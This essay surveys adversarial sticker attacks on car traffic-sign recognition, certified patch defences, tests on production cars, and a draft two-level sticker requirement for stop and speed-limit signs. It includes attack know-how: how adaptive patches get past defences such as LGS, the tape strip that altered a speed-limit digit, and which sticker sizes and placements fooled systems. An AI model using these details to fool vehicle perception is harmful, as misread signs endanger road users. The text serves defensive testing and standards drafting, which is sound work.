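The number of times a tester restarts the search for an attack can greatly affect the result. If each start has a 10% chance of finding a sticker that works, a tester who tries once will probably report that the system is robust, while one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of finding the weakness. The result also depends on how many signs each patch has to work on. When Hingun and colleagues computed a separate patch for each sign in their REAP benchmark, they roughly tripled the success rate against one adversarially trained detector.

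Published tests differ greatly in effort. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked each of 500 photographs from 80 random starts with 150 steps per start, or 12,000 steps per photograph. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, a patch covering 2% of the image left the undefended classifier with no correct answers. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) took 100 steps at a random position on each photograph of a German sign. Its patch covered 2.4% of the image, but the undefended classifiers got 70% to 81% of the signs right. Signs may be easier to classify than everyday photographs, but the second attack also used far fewer steps, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the difference.

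A tester can check whether an attack search ran long enough by doubling the steps and restarts. If the attack success rate rises noticeably, the first search was too short.

The attacker should also know about any defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares ordinary attacks with adaptive ones, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. One defence, LGS, looks for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can get past it more easily by adding a smoothness penalty. Two others, Zmask and Jedi, look for unusually strong activity inside the network and dense, irregular detail. They held up better because a patch needs these traits to work, so suppressing them also weakens the patch. A tester can't know in advance which kind of defence a supplier has built, so the attack has to run against the complete system with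 the defence switched on.

### How PatchCleanser proves a result

A search that fails to find a working sticker doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might still find one. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch within stated limits can change the output on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a certified defence that works with any image classifier and has become a common point of comparison.

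The method covers part of the photograph with a blank square and runs the classifier on the result. Xiang and colleagues call these squares masks, but "blanking masks" avoids confusion with the unrelated placement mask. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can use enough overlapping blanking masks that at least one covers the whole patch.

For an image *n* pixels wide, a patch *p* pixels wide and *k* mask positions along each side, the distance *s* between positions and the width *m* of the masks are

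$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the image) and six mask positions per side, *s* is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and *m* is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to fit inside the image. For example, the mask over pixels 33 to 96 completely covers a patch at pixels 50 to 81. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks.

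To certify a clean photograph of a stop sign, the tester checks that the classifier still answers "Stop" behind every single mask and every pair of masks:

$$36+\binom{36}{2}=36+630=666\ \text{views}$$

One wrong answer is enough to refuse the certificate. When the system is in use, it works as follows:

1. It classifies the image behind each of the 36 single masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
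2. If they disagree, it takes each view whose answer differs from the most common one and adds every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, the system returns it.
3. If no view passes this check, it returns the most common answer.

Suppose a sticker on a certified stop sign makes the system classify 34 of the 36 masked views as Speed Limit 45 and one as Yield. In the remaining view, the mask hides the sticker, and the system classifies the sign as Stop. Adding any second mask to that view produces one of the 666 views that the tester has already checked, so the answer stays Stop. In the Yield view, the sticker is still visible, but one of the second masks will hide it. That also produces a checked view, so the answer changes to Stop and the system rejects Yield. The system therefore returns Stop, even though most of the first answers were Speed Limit 45.

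The attacker can't make all 36 answers agree on Speed Limit 45 either, because the view that hides the sticker will always be classified as Stop. The proof doesn't depend on what the sticker looks like, so it covers every pattern, colour and ink. It also covers every position in the image, including on the letters. But it assumes that the sticker changes no pixels outside its square, which could be false if glare from retroreflective tape spreads across the camera image.

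Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that are classified correctly and have a certificate. It applies only to the classifier, so the proof doesn't help if the sticker stops the detector from finding the sign or shifts the box that the software crops to.

Certification also takes time. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues needed 0.67 seconds per image. A car at 25 mph travels 7.5 m in that time. Using fewer masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62% to 44%. Processing the masked copies of an image in parallel would make the full set of 36 faster.

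### How large a sticker the proof covers

"A 2% patch" here means 2% of the image. In a photograph cropped tightly to a stop sign, the sign fills 83% of the image, so the patch covers about 2.5% of the sign face. The table converts three patch sizes for the 30-inch sign and gives PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Patch width | Share of the image | Share of the sign face | Width on the sign | Certified accuracy |
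|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 2.5% | 11 cm | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 10% | 22 cm | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 30% | 38 cm | 20.5% |

The smallest patch in REAP covers 9% of a stop sign's face, and the paper bars that MohajerAnsari and colleagues put on a real sign covered 19%. A certificate for a 2% patch therefore does not cover either attack. For a 10% patch, PatchCleanser could still certify almost half of the ImageNet photographs, but traffic signs are harder to certify.

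McAfee's piece of tape would fit easily inside an 11 cm square. But a blanking mask that hides the tape can also hide the digit, and then the classifier can't tell 35 from 85. Saxena and colleagues measured this problem on German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. One of their classifiers misclassified about 3% of signs with a single mask near the border, and 50% to 59% with any one of the four masks over the centre. With that classifier, PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% of all signs and none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test. With a larger classifier, ResNet-50, it could certify 4.8% of all signs.

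To address this, they trained the classifiers on signs with pairs of blanking masks already in place, most often over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while the defended ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs fell only slightly, from 96.1% to 93.7%. They don't give a separate certified accuracy for speed limit signs after this training, so much of the gain could have come from signs with a distinctive outline or colour. A drafter should ask for the certified accuracy for each sign type.

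The same experiment shows how attacks and proofs complement each other. Under Saxena and colleagues' attack, the defended ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of signs correctly, while the proof covered 60.0%. The share it would classify correctly under every patch of that size must lie between these figures. The 85.7% is probably too high, because the attack targeted the classifier without its defence. A stronger attack or a better proof could narrow the range.

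### Several stickers, unknown sizes and detectors

Certified accuracy falls when the budget allows other shapes or more stickers. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle with up to 1% of the image's pixels, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square. It was 45.8% for two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square.

The proof requires checking views of the sign with twice as many blanking masks applied at once as there are stickers. With 36 possible masks to choose from, the number of views grows quickly with each added sticker. The times assume that 100 views are checked per second.

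| Stickers | Masks at once | Views to check | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 2 | 666 | 7 seconds |
| 2 | Up to 4 | 66,711 | 11 minutes |
| 3 | Up to 6 | 2,391,495 | 6.6 hours |

The classifier also has to recognize a sign when more of it is hidden. In the MRCert experiments, Zhou and colleagues certified 38.7% of ImageNet photographs against two 16-pixel patches and 15.6% against two 32-pixel ones. Two earlier methods couldn't certify any photographs against two patches of 48 pixels or more. On a tightly cropped 30-inch stop sign, two 48-pixel patches would be 16 cm squares that together cover 11% of the face. A limit that allows 10% coverage in two or three pieces is therefore at or beyond what these methods can certify.

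MRCert addresses another weakness. A tester issues PatchCleanser's certificates in advance, for clean photographs with known labels, but on the road there may be no way to know whether a sign is clean. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a sticker has already fooled the underlying classifier, the usual check will never certify the image, even when the defence recovers the right answer. By using more masks, MRCert could certify 35.1% of the ImageNet photographs that a 16-pixel patch had caused the classifier to misclassify.

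A proof of robustness can cover patches of unknown size as long as there is an upper limit, because a blanking mask that hides a 32-pixel patch also hides any smaller patch in the same place. The proof gives no guarantee for a sticker larger than the limit.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, 13 points more than PatchCleanser, with only one round of masks. Each mask blanks out part of the image, and the masks overlap so that exactly six of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the answers disagree, the method returns one that appears exactly six times, or the most common answer if there isn't one. This rule seems to leave a gap. With 36 masks, for example, the six that hide a sticker might all give Stop. If one more view also gives Stop and the sticker turns the other 29 into Speed Limit 45, no answer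 appears exactly six times, and the method returns Speed Limit 45. Unless the proof rules this out, a drafter shouldn't treat 75.5% as a guaranteed rate.

Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing a correct answer. HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), masks one part of the image at a time. It warns if the classifier labels any masked view differently from the full image, or gives it the same label with low confidence. If a sticker makes a stop sign read as Speed Limit 45, HiCert warns as long as the classifier, once a mask hides the sticker, reads the sign as Stop or misreads it with low confidence.

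On German signs with a 2% patch, HiCert certified 91.7% of photographs, compared with 74.3% for the earlier approach. On ImageNet, however, the share of correctly classified clean photographs that set off a warning rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. A system that always warned would get a certificate for every photograph, so a certified warning rate means little without the false alarm rate. The drafter also has to specify what the car does after a warning, because a car that ignores the stop sign gives the attacker the same result as a hiding attack.

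Some certificates cover more than a cropped image of one sign. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which certifies detectors against patches that hide objects from them, without prior knowledge of the patch's size, shape or position. A sticker on a sign is still a hard case, because masking the sticker also masks part of the sign that the detector has to find. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certificates to classifiers that list several objects in one image, as a street scene with several signs would require. Its certificate guarantees a minimum quality for the list. A supplier who offers any of these certificates should state which stages of the vehicle's software it covers.

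### Tests on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested complete systems by putting printed stickers on signs in front of four production cars from 2023 and 2024, without access to the cars' software. They reproduced three hiding attacks that had transferred between research models: RP2 and two later ones, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack separately on two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits and one recognized both, which made five car-sign pairs and 30 combinations of attack, detector and pair. The team drove each combination three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m from the sign.

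An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it, and for a speed limit sign, as the car passed it, because the cars didn't show a new limit until then.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, both on the stop sign and the same car, worked in all three runs. One was RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was SIB computed on YOLOv5. When the team swapped the two detectors, neither attack worked. A tester who tried only one attack on one detector could easily have concluded that this car was safe.

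The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. This is good evidence that results on research models overstate the threat to production cars, but much weaker evidence that any particular car is safe. With no successes in three runs, a tester can only rule out success rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

### From single frames to a whole approach

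Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. The three cars that kept a hidden sign in memory for a minute cleared it only after passing the place where it had been. Ordinary object tracking drops a sign within about three seconds, so these cars seem to store a sign's location until they have passed it.

A hiding attack on such a car therefore has to work for the entire approach. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of this with

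$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{n\,v\,t}}$$

Here *d* is the distance at which the system normally detects the sign, divided into *n* equal stretches, and *fᵢ* is the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack hides the sign. The car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorize a sign, so it covers a distance *vt* in that time. The exponent is the number of chances to memorize the sign in each stretch.

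They measured *fᵢ* for printed RP2 stickers on a stop sign, using a detector to which the attacker had full access.

| Distance | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with the sign hidden | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 56.8% |

At 25 mph, a car covers 5 m in 0.45 seconds. If memorizing a sign also takes 0.45 seconds, the exponent is 1 and the formula multiplies the six rates, which gives 0.65%. The average over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorizing times of 0.05 to 1 second is 6.6%. With the same calculation, SIB falls from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

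Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, which is doubtful because the sticker and the light stay the same throughout an approach. But the main conclusion for RP2 doesn't depend on this assumption. If the car can memorize the sign within 5 m, the attack can't succeed more often than it does in its worst stretch, where it hides the sign only 10% of the time.

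Sign memory can't fully explain why 28 attacks failed. All six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car without it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded had it.

The team tested at 5 mph for safety, which may also have helped the cars and led the results to understate the risk at normal speeds. Suppose a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time the car could memorize it, the car needs one second to do so, and it detects clean signs from 50 m. At 5 mph, the car gets about 22 chances, and the formula gives the attack a 9% chance of success. At 35 mph, the car gets about three chances, and the attack's chance of success rises to 71%.

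For appearing attacks, memory helps the attacker, because the car only has to accept the false sign once:

$$\mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{n\,v\,t}}$$

In this formula, *fᵢ* is the share of frames in which the car reports the false sign. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds on 3% of approaches and an appearing attack on 97%. Wang and colleagues also found a large gap between the two versions of SIB. With full access to the model, the estimated success rate over a whole approach was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. When they transferred the attacks to other models, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

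Speed has opposite effects on hiding attacks and appearing attacks. Driving slowly gives the car more chances to notice a hidden sign, but also more chances to accept a false one. A tester looking for the worst case should therefore include fast approaches for hiding attacks and slow ones for appearing attacks.

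## Writing the requirement, with a worked example

A search of the main vehicle safety rules and published guides to them found no figure for the size, position or number of stickers on a sign that a car must withstand. An official figure would save a drafter much of this work. UN rules do require manufacturers to assess attacks on their vehicles and test their countermeasures, so a patch budget, once written, could be used in those assessments and tests.

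### The German trial audit

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜViT worked in 2022 to develop general requirements, test methods and tools for AI in cars, which existing standards didn't provide (BSI, *AIMobilityAuditPrep*, 2022). The team wrote 50 requirements, partly by adapting ISO 26262, the main standard on dangerous failures in vehicle electronics.

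In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues tested three of the requirements on a traffic sign classifier. They chose sign reading from ten driving functions because it was simple to test, although they rated its relevance to safety as low. They trained a ResNet-18 on the German GTSRB dataset without adding altered images. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) reports that the model's normal accuracy was above 99% and gives the exact counts in the table.

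| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain, pass mark above 90% accuracy | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.7%): fail |
| 7, with another worst case | Digital PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, same pass mark | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.4%): fail |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data are independent | Inspection of the code and the datasets | Pass |
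| 33: someone can explain the model's decisions | Maps of the most influential pixels, for 60 images per sign type | Pass |

PGD (projected gradient descent) is a digital attack that may change every pixel of the picture, here by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This kind of limit can't describe a sticker, so the 21.4% is neither the best nor the worst case for stickers. Alagarswamy and colleagues note that physical attacks are the larger threat and that testing against them matters more.

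The pass on requirement 33 isn't evidence about stickers either. The maps showed that the classifier relied mostly on the centre of the image, where the symbol is. A designer would want this, but it also means that a sticker on the symbol could make the classifier much less accurate.

The audit procedure is more useful to a drafter than the results. For each requirement, the auditors choose and justify the parameters, describe the test, and give a verdict. They chose heavy rain and the 90% mark only as examples and leave the real values to experts on the particular function. A patch budget would fit into the first step. Without one, two auditors could apply requirement 7 to stickers and test different things.

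Von Twickel announced a follow-up project to try the requirements on industrial systems and write a technical guideline for vehicle approval. In July 2026, the German office also published a draft audit framework for trustworthy AI. usd's *A5* (2026) describes the framework as intended for everyone who provides, operates or oversees AI systems, so it is much broader than a test for systems that read traffic signs.

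### Vehicle standards and regulations

| Text | Main demand | Nearest thing to a sticker limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Control the risks of a function that works as designed but not well enough | None in published descriptions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set and verify safety requirements for AI in vehicles | 10% and 50% obscuration, in a separate worked example |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manage cybersecurity risks and test the countermeasures | An entry on manipulating what a sensor collects, with no size |
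| Draft UN regulation on automated driving, 2026 | Drive at least as well as a competent human | None in published descriptions |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Meet safety rules for highly automated driving | None in published descriptions |

The obscuration figures come from Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British Standards Institution (BSI). In its example, a stop-sign detector must keep a standard detection score of at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and poor light, with 0%, 10% or 50% obscuration and with no, minor or severe damage. These values come from a simplified list that Hawkins chose for the example, not from the standard. The guide doesn't define what the 10% is a share of, which part of the sign is hidden, or how many pieces the hidden area is in. The example also doesn't cover deliberate attempts to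 fool the detector. A drafter with access to the full ISO texts should check them for any figures that the published guides leave out.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares nine standards and rules and finds that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO 21448 therefore probably doesn't set a sticker limit. The paper's own risk assessment includes a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. It rates the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the overall risk as high. An assessment like this can justify having a sticker requirement, but this one gives no sticker sizes.

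UN Regulation 155, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex of threats that manufacturers must consider, but it has no entry for stickers or traffic signs. The closest entry covers manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The listed countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorized access, which doesn't help when the attacker never touches the car. However, manufacturers must also assess relevant risks outside the list, find another countermeasure if the listed one isn't enough, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. A sticker requirement could define what testing is sufficient for this threat.

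The 2026 rules are broader still. The new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show, through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, that the system drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). The draft counts as adopted unless countries object within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026). China published its standard on 30 July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. The standard covers driving tasks, communication with the user, safety assurance and remote assistance, according to TechNode.

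The comparison with a human driver supports the rule that a car should read any stickered sign that people can read, but the drafter still has to decide which stickers to test.

### Where the values can come from

For ordinary vandalism, the best source would be a survey of real signs. Road agencies already inspect their signs, and if inspectors photographed each one from the front, the coverage, number and position of the stickers could be measured from the photos. I found no published survey with these measurements, so a drafter would probably have to commission one. The drafter would need to measure only 59 randomly chosen signs with stickers to have a 95% chance that the highest coverage among them exceeds the coverage on 95% of all such signs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If one sign in 50 has stickers, finding 59 would mean inspecting about 3,000 signs.

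A survey will miss some of the largest stickers, because agencies have most reason to replace the worst signs quickly. It also records stickers put up by people who weren't thinking about cameras. But *The Outline of Deception* points out that an attacker often has to put the pattern up in advance and leave it exposed for a long time, so the sizes that survive on the street are still a rough guide to how large a pattern an attacker could leave up without it being removed.

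A requirement could take its size limit from a published attack, since each has worked on at least one system, but the sizes range from 0.2% of the sign face for McAfee's strip of tape to 37% of a stop sign for the largest patches in REAP. Much of the difference comes from where the stickers were placed and which model they had to fool. Many older attacks also used the easily fooled classifiers that Pavlitska and colleagues re-tested in 2024, so their sizes may be far too small to challenge a newer system. Researchers also tend to choose convenient sizes, and few look for the smallest one that works.

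A drafter could also ask what one person can put on a sign in, say, a minute. This is easy to measure with volunteers and a practice sign, and it fits the way security engineers rate the feasibility of an attack. The time trial is better for setting the number of stickers and the placement tolerance than for setting an area limit. For the tolerance, the tester can measure how far each sticker ended up from its intended position. The trial is a poor basis for an area limit because someone who has prepared a single large sheet can cover the whole sign in seconds.

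The last candidate is the largest sticker that a defence can provably withstand. That result holds however clever the attacker is, but the size depends on the state of the mathematics, not on what attackers do. PatchCleanser's results for an 11 cm square on a stop sign would not justify ignoring a sticker the size of an A4 sheet. A supplier should report the provable size next to the test result, but the drafter should not use it to set the limit.

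A survey is therefore the right basis for level one. For level two, a common sheet size is a reasonable starting point. Published attacks can show whether that limit is too small to matter, and tests with human readers can show whether it is too large.

### A two-level draft for the stop sign

The following draft is an illustration for the 30-inch stop sign. No agency or standards body has adopted its values.

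| Field | Level one: ordinary vandalism | Level two: deliberate attacker | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | At most 20% of the sign face (962 cm²) | At most 13% (625 cm²) | Measure inside the outlines and divide by 4,810 cm² |
| Number | One to five | One to three, at least 2 cm apart | Count; measure the gaps |
| Shape | Rectangles and circles of 25 to 192 cm² each | Rectangles at least 1.5 cm wide | Ruler |
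| Position | Random position and angle, entirely on the face | The most damaging position that the search finds in the open area | Photograph from the front |
| Closed area | None | Rectangle with corners at (±32, ±13) cm, around the word STOP | Compare with the drawing of the mask |
| Placement tolerance | 0.5 cm and 2° | 0.5 cm and 2° | Ruler and protractor |
| Colour and pattern | Fixed set of 50 ordinary stickers | Computed pattern in black and white, CIEDE2000 difference of at most 5 from the printed sample | Photographs of the set; colour-measuring instrument |
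| Material | Matte paper and glossy vinyl | The same, plus named retroreflective sheeting at night | Product names |
| Access to the system | None | Full access to the detector, classifier, tracker and any defence | Supplier's signed list of files |
| Effort | One random draw of 300 arrangements | 20 starts of 1,000 steps for each number of stickers | Logs and random seeds |
| Views | 5 to 80 m, up to 30° off axis | The same range for the search and the test | Surveyed track |
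| Light | Daylight above 10,000 lux; night with low beams | The same | Light meter |

The level-one limit is easy to meet because it matches the random stickers that barely affected Bayzidi and colleagues' classifiers in 2022. A system that is unusually bad with stickers will still fail it. A survey figure should replace the 20% when one is available. At least half of the 300 arrangements should have five stickers and cover 15% or more. Otherwise, most of the test could consist of single small stickers.

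The 625 cm² limit for level two is roughly the area of an A4 sheet, which an attacker can print at home. The sheet fits above or below the word STOP when turned sideways. For stop signs of other sizes, the limit is 10% of the face or 625 cm², whichever is larger.

The draft also has to define a missed sign. Wang and colleagues' criterion, a display before the car passes the sign, is too late for a car that brakes by itself. Hawkins makes the same point about stopping without hard braking. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration, the car must have reported the sign by the time it is at a distance of

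$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 37 m to stop from 30 mph and 11 m from 15 mph. An approach counts as a miss if, by that point, the car hasn't reported the stop sign or has stopped reporting it. Each test should split its runs equally between the two speeds.

| Test | Runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 46 approaches by day and 46 at night | At most one miss in each 46 |
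| Level one, stickers drawn into recorded drives | 300 arrangements, each on a different recording | No misses |
| Level one, printed | 30 of those arrangements, one approach each | No misses |
| Level two, day | Best two designs for one, two and three stickers, on both materials: 12 sets, 46 approaches each | At most one miss in each set |
| Level two, night | Best design for each number of stickers: 3 sets, 46 approaches each | At most one miss in each set |
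| Symbol test | 3 sets with stickers allowed on the letters, 46 approaches each | At most one wrong reading in each set; report missing readings too |
| False readings | 46 approaches to a yield sign with level-two stickers | At most one reported stop sign |

This comes to 996 approaches on a track, or about 50 hours at three minutes each. The last test is necessary because a car that reported a stop sign at every junction would pass all the others. The reader check comes before any driving. After it, the tester replaces level-one and level-two designs that people can't read, and keeps the symbol-test designs but reports them separately.

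By the rule of three, a pass in the 300 recorded drives rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A pass in the 30 printed arrangements alone could only rule out rates above 9.5%, so they are mainly a check on whether the recorded drives were realistic. Hawkins derives the acceptable miss rate from the number of missed stop signs that the safety analysis allows per 1,000 miles. Suppose a car passes 500 stop signs in that distance, one in 100 has stickers (a figure that would come from a survey), and the analysis allows 0.05 misses caused by stickers. The acceptable rate is then 0.05 ÷ (500 × 0.01), or 1%.

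Allowing no misses at all is hard on good suppliers. A system that misses only one arrangement in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing a test of 300 arrangements. If the requirement instead allows one miss in a test of 473 arrangements, the chance of failing drops to 8% with the same confidence. The drafter has to choose one version in advance and limit retests, because a system with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-arrangement test once, but about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

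For level two, at most one miss in 46 approaches gives 95% confidence that a given set of stickers succeeds less than 10% of the time. That is a lenient limit for an attack that stays in place, because if 1,000 cars with the same software pass a stop sign in a day and 9% miss it, 90 cars miss the sign. Showing a success rate below 1% would take 473 approaches for each set, or 5,676 for the daytime test alone. A drafter who wants the stricter limit will probably have to use recorded drives for most of those approaches, after checking them against the track results.

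The people who compute the stickers shouldn't have worked on the system, the same rule Hawkins applies to test images. The budget should also have a review date. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to report new attacks to the approval authority at least once a year, and that would be a convenient time to check whether level two is still demanding enough.

### Changing the draft for a speed-limit sign

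The common American Speed Limit 35 sign measures 24 by 30 inches, so most of the sizes barely change, but the definition of failure changes much more.

| Field | Stop sign | Speed Limit 35 sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign face | 4,810 cm² | 4,645 cm² |
| Level-one area | 962 cm² | 929 cm² |
| Level-two area | 625 cm² (13.0%) | 625 cm² (13.5%) |
| Closed area at level two | The word STOP | A box of 18 × 26 cm around each digit |
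| Failure | No stop sign reported before the braking point | Wrong number at any time, or no number when the car passes the sign |
| Speeds | 15 and 30 mph | 15 and 45 mph |
| Map data | Off | Off for the pass mark; repeat with it on |

When a car misreads a stop sign, the main danger is that it doesn't stop. A misread speed limit can make the car drive too fast or brake for no reason. The draft should therefore count wrong numbers separately from missing ones, and numbers above the true limit separately from those below it. It should set the strictest pass mark for readings that are too high.

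The search has to change too. For the stop sign, the tester only has to search for designs that prevent a correct reading. For the speed limit, the tester should run that search and a second one for designs that make the car read the highest limit it recognizes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes drive-by tests on an Israeli track in which each printed sign had its own target, from 30 to 120 km/h. The experimenters had first used a television in the test loop to narrow the candidates to a few dozen, then chose the final signs by hand. Showing designs to the car's own camera on a screen is a cheap way to decide which ones to print, but it can't replace the printed test.

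Memory also works differently for this sign than for the stop sign. A car that reads 85 instead of 35 has missed a real limit and accepted a false one, as in an appearing attack, so the slow runs matter more here.

The symbol test also matters more, because changing one digit changes the instruction. It should always include a strip of black tape 1.9 cm wide and 5 cm long, at the position that worked against the two Teslas, as well as the stickers that the search finds. The main test allows stickers on the words SPEED LIMIT. If readers start to mistake the sign for something else, the drafter should ban stickers there too.

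A car with a map of speed limits may show 35 whatever the camera sees, so the pass mark applies with the map off. The second run shows how much the map helps. The map will help less at roadworks, where the sign may be newer than the map.

### Common drafting faults

Five faults are easy to miss in a draft, but each one shows up in the test report or in a simple check.

- The area limit has no denominator. Hawkins's "10%" obscuration is an example. On the 30-inch stop sign it could mean 481 cm² of the face or 581 cm² of a tight box around it. If the sign fills a quarter of the picture, 10% of the picture would be 1,924 cm². The fault shows when two laboratories report the same percentage but their stickers differ in square centimetres.

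- The mask excludes a known weak point. To find out, the tester can run the search once more over the whole face. If the stickers gather in the closed area and the misses jump from one in 46 to 30, the main result says little about the system's weakest spot. In the draft above, the closed area around STOP is acceptable only because the symbol test is compulsory.

- A penalty stands where a limit should be. "Non-printability weight 0.01" is an instruction to an optimizer, and nobody can check it on a finished sticker. The fault is visible when the laboratory has the printed sticker, a ruler and a colour-measuring instrument but still can't say whether the sticker is within the budget.

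- The pass mark counts frames although the car acts on memory. Hawkins's example requires correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m. If every sign is in view for the same number of frames, a car that never sees one stop sign in 20 and reads the others perfectly meets that mark. A car that reads every sign in a third of the frames, and remembers it well before the braking point, fails. The tester can catch this by listing the result of each approach beside the average over frames.

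- The drafter has fitted the budget to what the system already passes. Typical signs are an oddly exact limit, such as 7.3%, a date on the budget that is later than the first tests, and no results from outside the limits. Hawkins describes increasing simulated haze until the detector's score falls below the required level, which is a good way to learn where a system fails. It becomes a fault if the drafter then writes that point into the requirement as the limit. A drafter can make this harder by publishing the budget before testing starts and requiring an unscored run at one and a half times the permitted area, about 940 cm² for level two, so that readers can see how close the limit is to the point of failure.
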